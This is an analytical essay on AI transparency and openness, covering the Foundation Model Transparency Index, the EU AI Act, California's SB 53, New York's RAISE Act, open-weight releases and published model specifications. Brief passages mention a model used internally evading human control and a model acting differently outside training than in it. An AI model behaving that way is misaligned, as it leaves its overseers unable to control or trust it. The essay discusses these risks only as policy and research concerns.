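The indicator on specialised access covers arrangements that give selected outsiders earlier or deeper access, for example to unpublished weights. A developer earns the point by saying whether it has such arrangements and roughly how many people in universities, industry, non-profits and government benefit. Only Amazon and IBM earned it. OpenAI named several organisations that had tested o3 before release, but got no point because it did not say whether the list was complete.

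The indicator on "intermediate tokens" covers the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A developer can earn the point by showing users this text, showing them a summary, or explaining why it withholds the text. OpenAI earned it with summaries of o3's reasoning and an explanation of why it hid the full text. The sample answer describes a company that hides most of the reasoning text to prevent distillation, the training of another model on its model's outputs.

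None of the 100 indicators concerns interpretability. The indicator on risks mentions trustworthiness, but its examples are robustness, reliability and calibration. The indicator on detailed architecture accepts a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. An engineer could use the file to build an untrained copy of the network, but not to find out why the trained network prefers one word to another. IBM could earn the five points it missed without anyone understanding its Granite model better.

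Leaving interpretability out of the index is defensible, because the index measures what companies choose to disclose, and no company can disclose an explanation it does not have. But a company could disclose which attempts it has made to explain its model and how much they left unexplained. The index already gives a developer that cannot measure the energy used in training the point if it states what information it lacks and why. A similar indicator for model internals would reward developers for admitting what they do not understand, without requiring a scientific breakthrough.

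In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) do count interpretability as part of transparency, grouping it with published weights as transparency about the model. They surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted transparency mainly to ensure accuracy and privacy. Only 28% of users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

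The researchers recruited people through an online research platform and their own networks, so these percentages may not hold for the general public. Still, one would expect this gap between users and builders if companies mostly publish technical documents. Someone checking a chatbot's medical answer would probably find a source citation more useful than a count of the model's weights.

### From voluntary questions to legal duties

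Companies can refuse to answer a university's questions, and often do. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google was more specific, arguing that the amount of training computation, combined with the number of weights and a description of the architecture, could help competitors copy its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer it.

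Lawmakers have to decide which of these reasons to accept, and whether a reason for withholding information from the public also justifies withholding it from a regulator. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What they may hold back | Treatment of internals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The public gets a summary of training data; regulators and business customers get technical documentation | Trade secrets from the public, but generally not from the regulator | Architecture and number of weights, but no duty to publish the weights | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
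| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models, with more duties for large companies | The public and a state emergency office | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | How large companies secure unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most heavily trained models | The public and a state oversight office | Similar to California | Similar to California | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
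| US federal purchasing rule | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | The agency that buys the model | Weights and other sensitive technical data, where practicable | No duty to explain them | Agencies had until March 2026 to adopt it |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what researchers call a foundation model. Since 2 August 2025, a developer that puts a new one on the European market has had four basic duties. It must write technical documentation and supply it on request to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities. It must give a shorter set of facts to companies that build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also publish a summary of its training data, which is the only one of the four duties that requires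 disclosure to the general public.

The technical documentation includes the architecture, the number of parameters (weights and similar values), the training methods, the main design choices and the amount of computation. Google and OpenAI declined to disclose several of these facts for the index, but European regulators can demand them. A company cannot refuse just because the answer contains a trade secret, but the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The AI Office may therefore learn facts about a closed model that never become public.

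The documentation rules require developers to describe what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The second item comes close to an interpretability requirement. If "parameters" meant every weight, no developer of a large language model could comply, but "as applicable" allows a less demanding reading, in which a developer explains its main design settings.

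The Act requires more where an AI system helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Developers of these "high-risk" systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. An employer might need to know what a candidate's score means and when it is unreliable. This is much less than explaining how the network computed the score. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

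### The Code of Practice and the documentation form

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission asked 13 independent experts to write a more detailed Code of Practice. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helps lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The code came out in July 2025. Developers may sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act. According to Wan and colleagues, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code by the time the 2025 index appeared. xAI had signed only part of it, and Meta had not signed it.

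The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns the Act's requirements into a list of questions. The form marks whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Authorities receive the answers meant for them only if they ask, and they must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The code only encourages signatories to consider making some of the information public, so a company can complete the whole form without telling outsiders anything new.

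Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the code, signatories also send the AI Office a safety report on each such model, and publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

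The code's examples of emerging safety measures include ways to make a model's reasoning text more transparent. The code does not require developers to use these methods or to explain the model's activations.

Companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on the index than the others. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the code, because it appeared midway through their work and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Companies that already disclosed more may have found it easier to sign.

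### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some developers of open models from writing the technical documentation and the information for business customers. To qualify, a developer must release its model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

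Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence does not meet the licence condition if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it fails this test even though most people can download the weights.

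The Act sets a lower bar than the Open Source Initiative, since a developer can qualify for the exemption without releasing its training code. The exemption in effect treats published weights as a partial substitute for documentation. This suits people who want to test or modify a model better than people who want to know how the developer trained it. The developer of an exempt model may tell regulators less about its design choices than the developer of a closed one.

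### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is the EU AI Act's main public disclosure, and it applies to both open and closed models. Under the Commission's template, developers must describe the types of data they used and the main sources. For data collected from the web, a large company must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected. For data licensed from publishers, it need only say whether it has such licences and what kinds of content they cover. The template protects trade secrets by limiting the detail required, so developers don't have to redact anything.

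Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published training data summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those for Apertus, a Swiss public model, and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. On 4 March 2026, they reported finding no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began, but this extension does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days too late. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can write a summary, rich companies can too. This shows that the paperwork is manageable, but it overlooks the legal risk. A company facing copyright lawsuits may give its opponents evidence by publishing a summary, whereas a team that has already published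 its data reveals little more. Fear of lawsuits helps explain the missing summaries, but it is not a valid excuse under the Act.

Companies risked little by ignoring the rule in its first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the Commission's template, so later editions of the index should show whether the threat of fines has made companies disclose more.

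### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The basic report covers the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It does not have to include the architecture, the number of weights or the training data. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These risks include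 events such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. It must cover how they secure unreleased weights against theft and how they manage the risk that a model used internally might evade human control. Neither requirement obliges them to explain what happens inside the model. The requirement to protect unreleased weights shows that legislators expected some developers to keep their weights private, at least for a time.

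Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least tell that something is missing, which is often impossible with a voluntary report. But the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

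SB 53 also gives some corporate promises legal force. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it does. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab's framework said it would commission an outside test before every major release, skipping the test could break the law. The law does not require the lab to include that promise, and it does not make general statements about openness enforceable.

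California regulates training data through a separate law, AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It has no general exception for trade secrets, and xAI challenged it partly on the ground that it would force the company to give them up.

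### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Developers have no duties under it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The act will require large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Developers will be able to redact what they publish, much as California allows. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish an annual report. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

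New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its dedicated office could give its officials more complete information than California officials get. Neither state requires developers to publish weights or sets a standard for how well they must understand their models.

### US federal rules

At the start of 2026, no US federal law required AI developers in general to publish information about their models. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

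The federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. A memorandum from the White House budget office, issued in December 2025, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules for language models. Agencies must obtain the seller's acceptable-use policy, a way to send feedback, guidance for users and documents such as a system card. The seller does not have to publish the materials it gives the agency.

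The memorandum carries out an order Trump signed in July 2025 to keep what he considers ideological bias out of the models agencies buy. Sellers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluation results. The order tells officials to avoid, where practical, demanding specific model weights or other sensitive technical data.

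## Does withholding a model's internals break a promise of openness?

None of these laws obliges a lab to publish its weights, so a duty to do so would have to come from the lab's own promises. The charge that closed labs have broken such promises rests on three premises:

1. The lab promised to be open.
2. An open lab lets outsiders inspect whatever matters about its models.
3. The internals matter, and the lab withholds them.

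If all three premises are true, and "open" means the same thing in the first two, the lab has broken its promise. Nobody disputes that closed labs withhold their weights, and researchers have explained in detail why outsiders need them. The argument is weakest where it links the first two premises, because a lab can promise some kind of openness without promising to let outsiders inspect its models.

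### Testing the argument against each promise

The argument that withholding a model's internals breaks a promise of openness fails against Anthropic because the company never promised to release Claude's weights. The other labs made several kinds of promises, and the argument applies to only some of those promises.

The charge of a broken promise is strongest when a developer has promised to release models. When Musk said that Grok 3's weights would be released in about six months, outsiders could check whether they were. "About" allows a delay of some weeks, but not an indefinite one. Mozilla's September 2026 ranking of leading models has a category, "weights promised, not shipped", for developers in this position.

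OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is a harder case. GPT-3 is a better example than GPT-4, which critics usually cite, because OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020, when the certificate still committed it to seek to open-source its technology. By Altman's account, OpenAI removed those words in 2022, the year before it released GPT-4. Even for GPT-3, OpenAI could answer that it had considered publishing the weights and decided that open-sourcing was not "applicable". To rebut this, a critic would have to show that OpenAI had stopped seeking to open-source its work, or that its reasons were ones a charity with that purpose could not accept. The charge of a broken promise is weaker still against Meta, because Zuckerberg reserved the right to stop releasing models before he published his essay in favour of releasing them.

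A promise to publish research covers a model's architecture and training method, which a research paper would normally describe, but not its weights, which are a product of the research. A lab can explain how it built a model without releasing it, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-3. OpenAI departed from its early statements when it withheld the architecture and training method of GPT-4. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had said it expected to publish less, but it did not cite competition, which was one of its two reasons for withholding the GPT-4 details.

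Withholding a model's internals doesn't break a promise to share benefits, because a company can give people a useful free chatbot while keeping every weight private. In a 2016 email, Sutskever expressly separated sharing the benefits from sharing the science, which weighs against counting knowledge of the model as one of the benefits.

A lab can also withhold a model's internals and still keep a promise to account for its conduct. It breaks that promise by leaving out a test or an incident it said it would report, which it could do even if anyone could download the model's weights.

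A critic may object that this is too legalistic. A promise depends partly on what the speaker leads other people to expect, and OpenAI's founders knew how the public would take the name, so their private emails cannot narrow a promise they made publicly. This is a good objection on behalf of someone who joined or gave money in 2016, but a weaker one for someone who began using ChatGPT in 2023, because the Charter had given public notice five years earlier. It also supports expecting published research better than it supports expecting published weights, which the founding announcement did not mention.

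### What outsiders lose without the weights

Scientists who use language models in their work provide the strongest support for the third premise. Michaelov and colleagues asked which conclusions a researcher can validly draw from experiments on a closed model, and described three problems.

Researchers who study closed models face what has been called the versioning problem. An experiment is useful only if the thing tested stays the same long enough for the results to apply again, but companies change their chatbots often, sometimes without announcing it. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A researcher who published the March results would have misdescribed the product people were using in June. No one can now repeat the comparison in full because OpenAI has withdrawn both of those versions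 of GPT-3.5. A researcher can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run the same file years later.

The credit assignment problem is that outsiders who see only a chatbot's replies can't tell which part of the system deserves the credit or blame for them. A chatbot contains more than a language model. If it multiplies two large numbers correctly, the model may have worked out the answer, or the product may have sent the numbers to a calculator. Hidden instructions, web search, memory of past chats and output filters can also change a reply. Even the choice of words happens partly outside the model, because the model produces probabilities and a separate procedure uses them to pick each word. Outsiders who have the weights can run the model alone.

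The information restriction problem concerns those probabilities. In one test, a character in a story has forgotten to bring a pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers compare the probability that the model gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with the probability of "water", which would not. A model that handles the physical situation well should satisfy

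*P*(leaves | story) > *P*(water | story)

A chatbot that completes the sentence with "clothes" gives a sensible answer but reveals neither probability. Researchers test grammar in a similar way, by comparing the probability of a correct sentence with that of a slightly altered, incorrect version. They could instead ask a chatbot which sentence is grammatical, but that also tests its skill at answering questions, and may overstate the grammatical ability of the large commercial models that have had the most training in that skill.

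Withholding a model's probabilities also matters outside the laboratory. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and most methods of estimating confidence use those probabilities. The doctor could ask the chatbot for a percentage, but the figure it writes is not guaranteed to match the probability inside the model.

The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts on each type of research.

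| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from its product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if researchers also get more than text | Yes |
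| Explain behaviour from activations | No | Sometimes |

Closed models do well in the top two rows. If a chatbot produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the chatbot. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in studies of how AI affects people, because those are the products people use. For most other work, they advise scientists to choose an open-weight model where they can, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore the problems. By the estimates Mozilla collected, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in September 2026, which weakens the defense scientists often give for using closed models, that they are the best available.

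Most of these problems could be solved without publishing the weights. A company could keep old versions running, offer the model without the surrounding product, and return the probability of any word a researcher chose. OpenAI came close to this with the original GPT-3, whose weights it never released. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides as much. Their findings on measurement and comparison therefore support better access, but only the study of activations requires seeing the internals.

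Some of what outsiders want to know about a model isn't in its weights. In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock complained that OpenAI's secrecy hid the environmental cost of its models, its use of copyrighted books and the treatment of the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for it. *Time* magazine revealed that those workers earned less than $2 an hour, which nobody could have learned from GPT-4's weights. A lab that published only its weights would still be hiding things that matter, so the second premise requires transparency as well as openness.

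### The case for data and code

Ai2 makes a similar point about research. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Hanna Hajishirzi, Ai2's senior director of AI, welcomed them. GeekWire reported that she also wanted open data, transparent training methods, shared evaluations and copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI had described the architecture of gpt-oss in some detail, including the number of layers, but had disclosed little about the training data beyond its focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

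Training data matters for interpreting test results. If the data included a test's questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers, and this is hard to check from the weights. Researchers can also test copies of the model saved during training to find when an ability appeared. This is why Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as only sometimes enough for explaining a model from its activations.

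*OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that even when a lab publishes its data and code, outsiders can't confirm how it made the model. Training is not exactly repeatable, because many chips work at once, and small differences in the order of their additions change the rounding and then grow. Someone who retrains the model from the published data and code gets a similar model with different weights, so they can't be certain that the lab used the data it says it used. The project therefore releases a small model with a verifiable record of the entire calculation that produced it, and describes the model as the first fully auditable language model.

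By that standard OLMo and BLOOM would fall short too, and almost no lab would ever have been open. The second premise is more plausible if it requires labs to release only what outsiders can use. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its members knew that many "open" releases lacked data and code, and argued about it. They also acknowledged that they could not afford to retrain a large model, so a full training recipe had little practical value for most of them. This does not answer Ai2's argument, because one well-equipped group can examine the data and publish its findings. But it shows that a release may be enough for a hobbyist even if it is inadequate for a scientist.

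### Labs that publish weights and call them open source

The argument also applies to labs that publish their weights, if they call the models open source. The second premise is then much stronger, because "open source" has a published definition that requires code and information about data as well as weights, while "open" can mean many things.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers called them open. They scored each on 14 criteria, including the code, training data, weights, documentation and licence, giving one point for open, half a point for partly open and none for closed. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, the makers shared the weights and almost nothing else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere ranked low, while OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat ranked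 near the top.

Their comparison of BLOOMZ with Meta's Llama 2 shows what the marks mean. The makers of BLOOMZ published the code for training and running it, documented its data at length and submitted papers to peer review. Meta introduced Llama 2 as "open source" and published scripts for running it, but no training code. It described the main training data as a new mix from public sources, and did not release the million or more human judgements it had used to improve the model's answers. Anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a consent form.

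Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, because a company gains the good reputation of open source without facing the scrutiny. They describe weights as a model's "most inscrutable element", so a company that releases only weights is releasing the part outsiders learn least from. They also noticed that companies often announced such models in blog posts with tables of test scores, which look scientific but have not been independently reviewed. *Wired* and *Fortune* repeated Meta's description of Llama 3 in headlines.

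The ranking counts all 14 points equally, a choice the two researchers admit others could make differently. The two entries for weights therefore count for no more than a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet, and some open-weight models come out barely more open than ChatGPT. For the scientists in Michaelov and colleagues' analysis, the difference is very large, because the weights alone solve the versioning problem and let them test a model separately from the product built on it. Meta deserved criticism for the label, but its release was still far more useful to researchers than a chatbot.

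David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader criticism in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They objected that Llama 3 offered little more than a download with restrictions on its use. They also argued that releasing a model does not by itself reduce the dominance of the few companies with the computing power, data and staff to build one. This is an objection to what companies say openness will achieve, including Zuckerberg's claim that open models free developers from dependence on a single supplier. Developers who build on Llama still rely on Meta to train the next one. The objection doesn't show that Meta broke a promise to publish weights.

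There is still a gap between how models are labelled and what their releases contain. None of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined in 2026 met the definition's data requirement. Many developers do, however, adopt a suitable licence. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report had a licence approved by the Initiative, though this does not mean the models meet its definition of open-source AI. A licence gives people permission to change a model, but they may still lack the materials to do it well.

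Mozilla counted well-known releases, so others may still meet the standard. It praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Soofi S, a German and English model, shows how a project can comply without owning all its data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that one source was a commercial collection the developers could not pass on. They published statistics about it and listed every other source with the amount used, which lets outsiders rebuild about 99% of the mixture. Stricter proposals for a European definition would still exclude Soofi S, because they require developers to be able to share all their training data.

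Calling an open-weight model "open source" misdescribes it, which is a different fault from breaking a promise. Meta delivered the weights it said it would. It could argue that no agreed definition of open-source AI existed when it released Llama 2 in 2023. But the older definition of open-source software ruled out licences that restrict who may use a product or for what purpose, and Meta's licence restricted both. OpenAI avoided the problem in 2025 by accurately calling gpt-oss "open-weight".

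### What closed labs publish instead

Labs that keep their weights private publish other information about their models, most commonly in system cards. A system card can include facts that no one could find in the weights, such as which outside groups tested the model. But the developer chooses the tests, and the card describes the model as it was on one date. Once the developer changes the model, the card describes a version that users no longer have. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality and problem-solving with only brief release notes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, objected in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that people who track AI's risks need better documentation than that.

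OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long statements of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. It ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, then instructions from companies that build on the model, then instructions from users. It also sets default behaviour that users can change, and illustrates hard cases with good and bad replies. For instance, if someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan without first lecturing them on ethics.

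Such a document lets people tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a policy. Someone who gets the lecture can tell that OpenAI did not intend it, and someone who gets the plan and disapproves can raise it with OpenAI. Lambert adds that software developers can see what future models are supposed to do, and regulators what a company cares about. None of this would be visible in the weights. A researcher with a complete copy of GPT-5 could observe the lecture repeatedly without learning whether OpenAI intended it.

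In the Model Spec, OpenAI also makes commitments about its own conduct. It promises to optimise ChatGPT's answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time spent in the app that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to verify this, because either aim can produce the same reply.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published in full in January 2026 for anyone to reuse. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote it mainly for the model and prefer explaining values to listing rules. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to generate examples and rank possible replies, and that the company can then train later models on the results. So the constitution is a public statement that also helps shape Claude.

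Neither document shows that a model behaves as its maker intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for the difference:

- OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- No training can cover every situation that arises among so many users.
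- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then act differently in a new situation.

The last reason would concern even a lab that tested its model thoroughly, because good answers to test questions do not show how the model produced them.

OpenAI has measured how often its models follow the Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations, with help from OpenAI's models, to test 225 clauses of the document. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, which means it departed from the Model Spec in about 77 conversations.

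Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the questions by importance or by how often such situations occur. The result therefore does not mean that ChatGPT misbehaves in 13% of real conversations. They also used everyday requests and left out images, attempts to trick the model, and tasks in which it acts on its own. OpenAI has changed the document since it trained the older models, which lowers their scores a little. The comparison between models is more informative, although a company that writes the rules, the test and the grader's instructions may overlook the same weakness in all three.

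Outsiders can run such tests too, since they need only the published document and the ability to send questions. *SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of models against their own makers' specifications. Its pipeline turned each specification into test questions and used language models as judges. Anthropic's models adhered best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's percentages, because the documents and questions differ. Publishing the specifications improved transparency by making the audit possible, but the auditors still faced the versioning and credit assignment problems that affect any study of a closed model.

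A high score might also show only that a model is generally well behaved, which Anthropic tries to allow for in its own tests. *Constitutional Adherence*, an online summary of the method, describes an investigator model that sets up situations where following the constitution means acting differently from an ordinary polite chatbot. Anthropic then scores Claude's choices from −3 to +3. Askell and colleagues promise that Anthropic will be open about departures from the constitution, for example in its system cards. That promise concerns the model's conduct, and Anthropic could break it by leaving out a failure it knew about.

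Anthropic wrote the constitution for the general versions of Claude and acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) report in *The Code Is Not the Law* that a spokesperson said models for the US armed forces "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". They also object to the name, because a state's constitution limits those in power, while Anthropic writes, interprets and revises this one itself. These exceptions matter more than the name for judging openness, because a reader of the published text cannot tell which rules apply to a model that Anthropic has adapted for a large customer.

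Readers also cannot tell how much influence the constitution has. The law professor Yuval Shany praised its detail but found little in it about how Anthropic uses it in training, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic's announcement lists several uses without indicating how much each one matters. In late 2025, weeks before Anthropic published the constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values, as the programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. The model could have invented the text, and outsiders depended on Amanda Askell of Anthropic to confirm that the company had used it in training. If the model's weights had been downloadable, other researchers could have measured how strongly it had memorised the passage without waiting for her reply.

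## Can a lab be open about a model that nobody fully understands?

Outside researchers with a copy of Claude's weights could not fully explain how its constitution affects its answers, and neither can Anthropic. A second argument that opacity conflicts with openness starts from this fact. People value openness because it lets outsiders understand a system, check it and hold its maker to account. According to this argument, if nobody can make sense of a large model's internals, publishing them achieves none of this, so a promise of openness is worth little even when a lab keeps it.

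The argument does not depend on any lab hiding anything, so it applies as much to Ai2, which publishes almost everything, as to OpenAI. It rests on the assumption that outsiders gain nothing from something they cannot understand.

### Intelligent openness

A well-known standard for useful disclosure comes from the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012). Britain's national academy of sciences was writing about research data, years before anyone had built a large language model. It held that merely disclosing data has very little value, and called for "intelligent openness", under which data must be:

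- **Accessible:** people can readily find the data and get it in a form they can use.
- **Intelligible:** people who want to scrutinise it can follow it, which may require different versions for specialists and the public.
- **Assessable:** people can judge how reliable it is, and how competent and independent its producers are.
- **Usable:** others, at least other scientists, can reuse it, often for a new purpose.

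The table applies these requirements to the two things labs most often publish.

| Requirement | The weights of Llama 3.1 405B | A closed model's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes, for anyone who accepts Meta's licence | Yes |
| Intelligible | No, apart from small parts that specialists have worked out | Mostly, for a reader with some background |
| Assessable | Partly: anyone with the hardware can test the model, but Meta has not disclosed where the training data came from | Partly: the card reports tests that outsiders often cannot repeat |
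| Usable | Yes: developers can run and adapt the model | Only as information |

The second requirement is the only one the weights clearly fail. A table of rainfall figures is useless to someone who cannot tell what the columns mean, but a developer can run, test and retrain a model without knowing what any of its weights do. The argument is therefore wrong to claim that publishing something unintelligible achieves nothing.

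One of the Royal Society's own examples involves data that the publishers had not yet interpreted. In May 2011 a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli* began spreading from Hamburg. It infected about 4,000 people and killed more than 50. Scientists at BGI-Shenzhen in China, working with colleagues in Hamburg, released a draft of the strain's genome, a long string of letters, under an open licence. Specialists on four continents assembled the genome within 24 hours. Within a week they had filed two dozen reports, which helped to show how the strain spread and which antibiotics worked against it. The specialists could interpret the genome so quickly because the scientists released it before understanding it themselves.

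Geneticists could compare the new strain with related ones and look up genes whose functions were already known. Nobody has a comparable catalogue for the weights of a new language model, so understanding them after publication takes much longer.

### Seeing without knowing

In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised many demands for transparency for assuming that observing a system produces insight, and that this insight gives people the knowledge they need to govern it. But observers may be unable to interpret what they see, or they may understand it but have no power to change it.

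Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, write that developers do not always fully understand their own systems, which also change over time. They and their colleagues had tried to write clear accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. The organisations held information that the researchers lacked, some facts remained uncertain, and the work took more resources than expected. If ordinary public data systems are this hard to explain, making a language model available to download will not inform many people.

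Disclosure can leave people worse off. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that information about a model may give people a false sense of power if they cannot act on it, and that it can shift responsibility onto users. For instance, a company could tell someone harmed by its model that they could have inspected the weights.

Ananny and Crawford ask whether looking inside the black box is too little to demand. They propose looking across the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software. For an AI lab, this would include who chose the training data, who approved the release and who must answer for mistakes. Their argument counts against treating a release of weights as enough for accountability. But they do not recommend secrecy, and their argument gives a lab no reason to withhold the weights, since outsiders who cannot see a model's internals have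 no chance of explaining them.

### Withholding and not knowing

The simplest reply to the argument from unexplained internals is that a lab cannot disclose what it does not know. Nobody accuses a hospital of secrecy because its doctors cannot name the cause of a disease that medicine has not explained. This reply applies to explanations that a lab lacks, but not to weights that it has and withholds.

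Once Anthropic's researchers find out how Claude performs a task, the company can no longer cite ignorance as its reason for not explaining it, and must choose whether to publish the finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. That gives the company a reason to keep some of its findings private. The conflict with openness may therefore grow as interpretability improves, because the company will have more findings it could withhold.

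Another reply is that being open means not withholding anything, even if nobody fully understands what is shared. A public library is open to people who cannot follow its physics textbooks, and the Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people be free to study a system, not that they succeed in understanding it. This is a sound defence of Ai2. It helps less when a lab has justified its releases by the benefits of scrutiny, as Zuckerberg did in 2024 when he said that open models are safer because many people can examine them. Anyone who makes that argument should also say how little an examiner can currently learn from the weights.

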